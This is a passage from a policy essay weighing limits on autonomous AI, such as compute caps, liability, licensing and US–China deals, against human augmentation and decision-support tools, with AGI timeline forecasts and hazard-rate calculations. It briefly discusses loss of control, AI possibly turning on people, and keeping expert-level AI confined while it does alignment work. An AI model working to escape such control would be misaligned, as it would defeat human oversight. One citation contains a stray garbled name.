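Better methods would weaken a fixed cap on computation even if nobody cheated. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could do within the cap what once required eight times the computation. Regulators would have to lower the cap by about 65% a year to hold capability steady. Developers could also connect many small systems, each below the cap, or use chips made before the rules took effect.

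No government has capped the computation used for AI. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union requires extra safety testing and reporting for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These rules are a first step toward a cap because they use the same measurement a cap would need, but they do not stop anyone from building a larger model.

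### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that a company was careless. For AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless. Developers who left out or limited one of these properties could qualify for a safe harbor that protects them from strict liability.

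Suppose selling an agent instead of an adviser would earn a company an extra $50 million a year but carry a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If victims could prove carelessness only one time in five, the company would expect to pay $20 million, so it would sell the agent. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so the company would expect to pay the full $100 million and would sell the adviser.

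If the company has only $2 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected payment falls to $20 million and the agent is profitable again. A large company could exploit this by putting the agent in a small subsidiary. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the damages the company couldn't pay, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that destroyed the insurer too. Liability therefore suits accidents that leave a company in business and victims able to sue.

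Legislatures would have to pass such laws, and the European Union has partly done so. From December 9, 2026, its member states must apply new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. Victims must show that the product was defective, but they do not have to prove carelessness. The rules make no special case for autonomous systems, so they give developers less reason to build AI advisers than Aguirre's plan would.

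### Licensing and human decisions

Aguirre would also require developers to prove that they can control the most dangerous systems before building or releasing them, similar to the approval process for new medicines. A government agency would have to judge the proof, which is difficult when the developers do not fully understand their systems. Companies could evade the rules by moving abroad or by dividing an agent into parts that each qualify for a lower risk category.

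China already has something similar. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. The assessment focuses heavily on political content. China's system shows that a government can require permission before release, but also that officials may use this power for purposes unrelated to preventing loss of control of AI.

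Some supporters of augmentation oppose central control of AI. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that locking down AI development would give a few companies or officials dangerous power over everyone else. Drago and Laine would rather reduce the risks with defensive technology and spread AI tools widely, so that people remain economically useful and keep their bargaining power. Their objection is serious, but distributing AI tools widely makes it easier for someone to turn one into an autonomous agent.

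Rules requiring a human decision are narrower and easier to pass. Since 2025, California law has required that a doctor or other qualified professional, not an AI system, make any health insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The European Union's AI law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those requirements by up to 16 months.

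A company can obey such a rule on paper while its staff decide nothing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer program in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. At 1.2 seconds each, the reviews would take about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A useful law therefore has to address how people review decisions, for instance by requiring audits of a sample, though companies will resist the cost.

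### MacAskill's proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks many plans for controlling AI would restrict too much AI development. Several would place all frontier development under one international project, which would delay excellent forecasting systems along with dangerous agents. In a note for Forethought, he proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities and funding the most helpful ones.

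The restriction would apply to AI that is trained with computing power above a high threshold and is meant to be capable of automating AI research or chip design, or of helping create technologies such as engineered pathogens. Only the international project could train such systems.

MacAskill singles out AI research because AI that fully automated it could improve itself extremely quickly. Little time might then pass between the arrival of AI people can easily control and the arrival of a superintelligence they can't. One company or country could also turn a small lead into an overwhelming advantage.

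He offers two ways to enforce the rule. The stricter one would require companies to get permission for every large training run. The other, which is riskier, would let them train freely but make it illegal to produce a result that makes AI significantly better at automating AI research. In either case, only a handful of companies could afford such large runs, so inspectors could test a model repeatedly during training or even work inside the company. Those who broke the rule could lose the right to train models or go to prison.

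Governments could offer grants, prizes and purchase commitments for AI that forecasts events, analyzes policy, helps people think through ethical questions, finds agreements between rivals or teaches decision-makers quickly. MacAskill calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". He hopes AI will far surpass humans at some of them, as it already does at chess, before more dangerous systems arrive.

The plan has a political advantage over a general ban because companies could still sell profitable AI. Other countries would share the benefits and have less reason to build their own dangerous systems. A government might even want a rival to have some of these tools, since both would gain if they could find good treaties more easily.

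Its main weakness is that the line between permitted and forbidden AI is hard to draw. A reader of the note asked how anyone would define AI that can meaningfully do AI research. MacAskill partly answers this in the note by pointing out that laws against fraud work even though none lists every kind of fraud. But a model that writes ordinary software well can also write the software that trains models, so companies could not easily sell one ability without developing the other. MacAskill also admits that someone might retrain a permitted model to give it forbidden abilities.

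Recent progress makes this limit harder to maintain. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 already chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. A rule that might once have prevented companies from developing this ability would now require them to give up something they use every day. They would probably resist that more than MacAskill expects, since speeding up their own research may be worth more to them than any single product. The payments for helpful AI do not depend on solving this problem, so governments could start them first.

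### AI that complements workers

Economists worried about jobs have made similar proposals. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers, companies and governments pay too much attention to AI that imitates people. If inventors had automated every task in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics for little work, but no vaccines or airplanes. Most of the growth in living standards came from doing new things. Workers also keep their bargaining power if a technology makes them more useful, but lose it if a machine can replace them.

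In 2023, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued for AI that gives workers better information and lets them do more expert tasks, for example by helping an electrician diagnose an unusual fault. They recommended public funding for such tools, a stronger voice for workers, and equal taxes on hiring people and on buying machines or software.

American taxes favor machines and software over labor. In 2020, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts, partly because companies could immediately deduct the full cost of these purchases. That deduction began to shrink in 2023, but a July 2025 law permanently restored it in full, along with immediate deductions for developing software in the United States.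 The gap is probably close to the 2020 estimate again.

Most of the tax difference between employing a worker and buying software comes from taxes on wages. The employer and worker together pay $15,300 in payroll taxes on a $100,000 salary, while a $100,000 software purchase incurs no payroll tax. Deducting the software immediately instead of over three years saves the company only about $1,300 more, assuming a 21% corporate tax rate and a 7% interest rate. Companies that rent AI by subscription could already deduct the cost at once, as they do wages.

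Immediate deductions matter more for building AI. If $300 billion of the four technology companies' 2026 investment is qualifying American equipment, deducting it at once instead of over the usual six tax years is worth about $7 billion to them. That is nearly four times what brain-interface companies raised in the same year.

Congress could cut payroll taxes or make companies deduct AI equipment more slowly. Companies would respond to slower deductions by classifying equipment differently or building data centers abroad. South Korea reduced a tax break for automation in 2017, a change newspapers called the first robot tax, but the United States has moved in the opposite direction.

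Taxing workers and AI systems equally would change only decisions where the two cost about the same. If a worker costs $100,000 before the employer's payroll tax, the tax raises that to $107,650, which makes an equally good AI system at $104,000 cheaper. Without the tax, the company would keep the worker. But if the system costs $10,000, no plausible change to payroll taxes would save the job. AI agents are already far cheaper than people for many office tasks, so this measure will have less effect as their work improves.

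Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object that automation can also spread skill. In their example, London taxi drivers used to earn more because they had memorized thousands of streets. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, which hurt those drivers but augmented the skills of many other people, allowing them to drive for a living.

In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported on 5,172 customer-service workers who received suggestions from AI trained on past conversations. The workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less experienced resolved about 30% more, while the best gained little. A subsidy that excluded every tool that automates a skill would exclude tools with benefits like these.

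For anyone who wants people to stay in control, whether a tool leaves someone in charge of the work matters more than what it automates. The navigation software left the driver in charge, but driverless taxis do not have one. A government could therefore support only tools that a person directs, whichever skills they automate.

### Public opinion

Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities want slower, more careful AI development and do not want AI that replaces them. In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, ran the survey. It also campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its choice of questions calls for some caution.

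People are much more favorable toward AI with a defined job. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 74% of Americans wanted AI to play at least a small part in forecasting the weather, and 66% in developing medicines. Most wanted it to play no part in advising people about their religious faith.

The public also distinguishes treatment from enhancement. In a Pew survey from late 2021, 77% favored brain implants that would help paralyzed people move. But 56% thought widespread use of implants to help people process information faster would be bad for society, while 13% thought it would be good.

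Pollsters rarely ask people to choose directly between AI that advises and AI that acts. But the surveys as a whole suggest that politicians would find it easiest to support advisory AI and medical implants, and much harder to defend enhancement of healthy people. The surveys provide less evidence on whether voters would accept the drawbacks of restricting AI, such as higher prices or later cures.

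### Competition between companies and countries

Competition threatens every measure that slows autonomous AI. A company that restrains itself may lose customers to one that does not, and a country may fear losing a military advantage. National laws can solve the problem for companies within a country by applying the same rule to all of them, but no authority can impose a common rule on both the United States and China.

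In this example, two countries each decide whether to use only AI tools or to build autonomous AI as well. The table shows how well one country does, on an arbitrary scale.

| This country's choice | Rival uses tools only | Rival builds autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 10 | 2 |
| Autonomous AI | 12 | 4 |

This country gains 2 points by building autonomous AI, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both build it and get 4 points, when they could have had 10 if neither had built it.

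Restraint would become the better choice if augmentation were worth more than 2 points and only countries that limited themselves to tools could have it. But a country that builds autonomous AI can usually have augmentation too. Its officials can use the same forecasting tools, and its patients can get the same implants. Augmentation then adds equally to both rows, so it doesn't change which choice is better. Countries may adopt it without giving up autonomous AI.

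The evidence suggests that governments will adopt some forms of augmentation. China named brain-computer interfaces a strategic industry in 2025 and wants two or three world-class companies by 2030, according to بيل and colleagues. Several provinces have set up investment funds and are supporting hospitals that run trials. Venture investors put about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) into Chinese neurotechnology in the first half of 2026. Rivalry therefore speeds up this kind of augmentation, although the companies are mainly developing medical devices.

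Genetic amplification offers a government much less. If officials value a benefit 7% less for each year they have to wait, a program that takes 25 years to produce results has to bring more than five times the benefit of an immediate one to be worth as much to them. Few governments plan that far ahead. Advisory AI produces benefits almost immediately, but so do AI agents, and armies and companies will often want both.

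Keep The Future Human challenges the numbers in the table. Aguirre argues that neither country would control a superintelligence, so the winner of the race would gain nothing. If leaders agreed, they might value building autonomous AI while the rival showed restraint at 1 point instead of 12, and would then prefer tools. But they would have to be persuaded of a danger that has not fully appeared, and those who expect to control the system will still see an advantage in being first.

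IFP wants the United States to use its lead in AI to choose which capabilities arrive first. American private investment in AI was more than ten times that of any other country in 2024, and controls on chip exports slow China down. If China were 12 months behind and moving at the same speed, American developers could spend up to a year on defensive tools before China caught up. But the lead helps only if a government makes companies use it this way, and IFP acknowledges that export controls can't preserve it forever.

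A group of governments could also share some benefits of augmentation, such as its best forecasting systems, medical discoveries and safety research, only with countries that accepted inspections and limits on dangerous AI. If access were worth more than 2 points in the table, restraint would become the better choice for each member. MacAskill's plan includes part of this idea by giving other countries access to helpful AI. Excluding a country that broke the rules would be hard, because it could steal a model or build a similar one within months.

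## Is there enough time for augmentation to come first?

There is probably not enough time to make people much more intelligent before AGI arrives, unless governments hold AI back for several decades. Even if everything goes well, the first researchers to benefit from strong genetic amplification will not start work until about 2056, but some forecasters think AI may beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Decision support is the only kind of augmentation that could help that soon.

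### The case for AGI within a few years

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down, meaning one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would count as AGI.

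Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now advancing AI about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI has therefore multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. When they extended several recent trends, most of the resulting dates for the superhuman researcher fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

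METR's estimate is uncertain, since it would not be surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3 and 3. Some of the trends also rely on AI company staff's reports of their own productivity, which people judge badly. The forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August. The forecasts may move again, but all the changes since December 2025 have been toward earlier dates.

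### The case for a longer wait

TsviBT thinks nobody should be as much as 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He argues that AI has improved so quickly largely by absorbing what people had already worked out and written down. This would explain why models know so much but need far more examples than a person to learn something new. If so, recent progress is weak evidence of how soon AI will match people's ability to form new concepts, and researchers may still lack some of the ideas that AGI requires. He adds that faster coding does little to speed up the most important research, because coding was never what limited it.

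In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo answered the common claim that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is about to stall. He said AI has overcome every supposed barrier within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining candidate is deep learning's need for so many examples, but that this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. TsviBT's second point is also weaker now, because METR's estimate covers the overall pace of AI progress, not just coding, and in *TasteVal* a model chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. TsviBT could still be right if these gains only speed up work on existing methods and AGI needs different ones.

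Other sceptics doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls this the loudest objection to slowing AI. One sceptic points out that radiologists still have jobs, though AI was supposed to replace them years ago. This is a good reason to expect companies to adopt AI slowly, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, which depends on what AI can do inside the companies that build it.

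### What ten years' faster amplification would be worth

TsviBT argues that speeding up amplification is worthwhile even if AGI will probably arrive first. His calculation uses a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived yet. He treats the arrival of AGI as a catastrophe, but assumes that amplification removes the danger once enough enhanced adults are at work.

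If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance of getting through n years without AGI is (1 − h)ⁿ. Bringing maturity forward from year 50 to year 40 makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived in the ten years between, so

reduction in risk = (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰.

At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the reduction is 0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, it is 0.0148 − 0.0052 = 0.0096, or about 1 point. TsviBT calls 10% an extremely aggressive assumption, but Lifland and colleagues' forecast for the period before 2028 implies a rate of roughly 30% to 60% a year. At 30%, the reduction is less than one in a million.

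| Hazard rate | Even chance of AGI within | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 34 years | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 30% | 2 years | 0.00006% | 0.000002% | 0.00006 points |

The reduction is largest at a hazard rate of about 2%. At much higher rates, AGI will almost certainly have arrived before year 40, so it hardly matters when amplification would have matured. At lower rates, such as the 1% that might apply under a lasting but imperfect pause, people are likely to reach year 40 safely, but the following decade holds less danger to remove.

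Short forecasts change the result less if people are unsure which hazard rate is right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that existing methods lead to AGI, with a hazard rate of 30%, and a 20% chance that AGI needs new ideas, with a rate of 2%. Someone who believes this is about 85% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. Faster amplification still reduces the risk by 1.6 points, nearly all of it from the slow case, where the reduction is 8.2 points. This is a much stronger argument for working on amplification than any single hazard rate above 10% would give.

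### Assumptions behind the calculation

The most important assumption is that amplification ends the danger. Enhanced people might fail to solve alignment, or might build AGI themselves. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives before amplification matures and a 40% chance if it arrives afterward. The 5.2 points at a 5% hazard rate would then shrink to a tenth, about 0.5. If enhanced people made AGI more dangerous, developing amplification sooner would increase the risk.

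The calculation also assumes that work on amplification does not affect when AGI arrives. If companies rushed to build AGI before enhanced people could stop them, and this raised the yearly chance of AGI arriving from 5% to 6.2%, the added risk over 40 years would cancel the benefit of finishing amplification ten years sooner.

Ten years is also a large acceleration. Doubling the pace of research might bring forward a genetic method that is 30 years away by only five years, because the children still have to grow up. Moving maturity from year 30 to year 25 reduces the risk by 6.3 points at a 5% hazard rate, 2.9 points at 10% and only about 0.01 points at 30%. These reductions are larger than those in the table's last three rows because the dates are nearer.

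### Why slow methods need a halt

Suppose governments completely prevent AGI for D years, after which the hazard rate is h. If amplification matures in year T, the chance of getting there first is

(1 − h)^(T − D).

TsviBT points out that finishing amplification a year sooner helps as much as making the pause a year longer. But if AI developers can pick up where they left off, a pause has to last almost as long as amplification takes. If amplification is 30 years away and the hazard rate is 30% per year once the pause ends, a ten-year pause leaves a 0.08% chance that amplification comes first, and a 25-year pause leaves a 17% chance.

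In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They expect that even if today's AI helped doctors make people much smarter than Einstein, those people would need years or decades to solve alignment and could not do it during an arms race. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. They say that people who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown and argue about enhancement later.

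TsviBT adds that a pause needs something like enhancement. He compares a pause to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which keeps it afloat for a while but is wasted if nobody repairs the hull. The argument is persuasive if ordinary researchers can't solve alignment even with more time. If they can, governments could use the pause for alignment research without waiting for a new generation.

A long halt would also have drawbacks. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. He insists that policymakers weigh the technology's benefits as well as its risks. About 60 million people die each year, so nearly two billion would die during a 30-year halt. Some of them might have lived much longer with medicine that advanced AI helped develop.

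### "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, was published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. It lays out Plan A, a recommendation for how governments should handle superintelligence, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the delay would work. Each country would let the other inspect its data centers, and together they would gradually raise the level of AI that companies may build. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems, confined to guarded data centers, would then work on alignment until people trusted the results enough to go further.

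Human enhancement plays no part in this strategy, because AI does the research that Yudkowsky and Soares would give to enhanced people. None of the plan's 17 supplements is about enhancement, though one is about decision support, which has a large role. Voters, politicians and journalists in the scenario rely on AI forecasters and advisers to see where each policy would lead, and this is supposed to make governments wise enough to carry out the rest of the plan.

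A reader asked why even Plan S, an alternative with a longer halt, left out enhancement. An AI Futures Project author replied that enhancement was only one way for the world to prepare, alongside better public debate, reliable lie detectors and stricter standards of proof for AI companies. The author also feared that enhanced children might grow up to build superintelligence faster, and admitted some reluctance to raise a subject that upsets people. The reader answered that enhancement is exactly what the extra time should be for. They disagreed mainly about alignment, which the reader suspected was as far beyond today's researchers as a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks.

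Kokotajlo's view is closer to the reader's than this exchange suggests. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he said a decade of alignment research by people alone would probably not be enough. But he expects the missing ability to come from AI systems that think a hundred times faster than people, so his plan depends on keeping those systems under control while they work.

### Which methods would fit the delay

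Ten extra years would not bring strong genetic amplification in time. The table uses the earliest plausible dates for each method.

| Method | In 2030 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | In wide use | In wide use, with much better models |
| Selection among 5 to 10 embryos | A child born in 2027 is 3 | The same child is 13 |
| Selection among 500 embryos from stem cells | No births | The oldest child is about 7 |
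| Repeated selection | No births | The oldest child is 4 at most |
| Editing adult brain cells | Laboratory research | Perhaps early human trials |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Medical use | Wider medical use, with gains for healthy people uncertain |

Among strong augmentation methods, only one for adults could conceivably work in time. TsviBT thinks each tenfold increase in a brain implant's electrode count may take several years, and that strong amplification may need several such increases. If each took four years, three increases would take implants from today's thousand electrodes to a million by about 2039. Researchers would still have to learn how to use them to improve someone's thinking. The scenario author who answered readers does not expect implants to raise intelligence by 45 to 60 IQ points, and said that believing this would probably have led to a different scenario.

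To use strong genetic amplification, governments would have to keep a deal in force until at least the late 2050s, and then longer while the enhanced researchers work. One of the plan's authors puts the chance that the deal collapses or becomes much less effective within five years at 35% to 40%. If that risk stayed the same, the deal would have about a 40% chance of surviving largely intact for ten years and a 5% to 8% chance of doing so for thirty. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for the risk: arms-control treaties often break down, a country might train AI on hidden chips, and better chips and methods would eventually let small groups build dangerous systems.

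A reader of the plan suggested a more durable delay, in which governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the deal then failed, companies would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would leave time to negotiate again. The reader wanted some genetic engineering to take place in the meantime. One of the plan's authors thought this proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a larger advantage if few other chips existed. The proposal would suit enhancement much better than Plan A does, but it would be harder to achieve, and the authors give even Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

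### Could AI speed up biology and neurotechnology?

Some readers thought the authors had underestimated how much AI would help with enhancement. If Plan A's AI systems cure cancer by 2035, they may also work out how to deliver gene editors to the brain or build much better implants. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that AI designed for biotechnology could speed up the work.

AI can speed up the research behind a genetic method, but the children must still grow up. If AI cut ten years of laboratory work to one, a genetic method that now needs 30 years would still take 21. Work started now would finish in 2047, too late for Plan A. Adult methods avoid that wait. Suppose one needs ten consecutive rounds of experiments, each lasting 18 months because it takes that long to tell whether people have improved, for a total of 15 years. If AI chose the experiments so well that four rounds were enough, the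 method would take six years. Rapid progress in AI is therefore a reason to prefer adult methods, even for someone who now agrees with TsviBT that genetic methods are more likely to work.

Methods for augmenting adults still face obstacles that intelligence alone may not remove. By adulthood the brain has cut back many of its long-range connections and fixed others in place. One of the people behind a well-known proposal to edit adults' genes called it very overoptimistic in the discussion of Plan A. This commenter thinks adult editing needs major breakthroughs, but that genetically engineering embryos will quite likely work within a couple of decades.

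The order of events is a more serious problem. AI able to make neuroscience several times faster will probably speed up AI research even more, because a programmer can test a new training method in days without recruiting volunteers or waiting for them to heal. In an open race, then, AI's help with neuroscience would probably arrive together with AGI or after it. Governments could avoid this by halting general AI and allowing only systems that do biology. Plan A would also avoid it by holding AI at expert level for several years. But by then an enhanced scientist would be competing with vast numbers of AI researchers and would add little to the amount of research. Enhanced people would be more useful for checking whether the AI systems' alignment work was sound, a task at which Yudkowsky and Soares expect ordinary people to fail.

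### Decision support as the method available now

Decision support avoids most of these problems because it does not require surgery, a lasting treaty, or waiting for children to grow up. It also improves whenever AI does, so unlike genetic enhancement, it does not fall behind when AI progress speeds up.

On short timelines, augmentation's main value may be to help governments agree to slow AI. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, in which governments reach such a deal. If the risk without a deal is taken as 50%, each percentage point added to the chance of Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.35 points. Better forecasts and negotiating tools that raised that chance from 10% to 15% would therefore cut the risk by 1.75 points. Nobody knows whether the tools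 could do that much, but even a tenth of that effect would far exceed the benefit of faster genetic amplification at a 30% hazard rate. A successful deal would also give genetic methods some of the time they need.

Advice does not make institutions decide faster. Kokotajlo expects human thinking to limit how quickly society changes even when everyone has AI assistants, and a parliament with perfect forecasts still has to debate and vote. Leaders already have good forecasts of many dangers, but they may ignore advice they dislike.

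The shortest timelines are a problem even for decision support. If a tool for treaty negotiators takes 18 months to build and work starts now, it will be ready in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have replaced the best human researchers before then. On that forecast, the tools most likely to matter already work, such as the forecasting bots that have caught up with professionals, and the urgent task is to get officials to use them.
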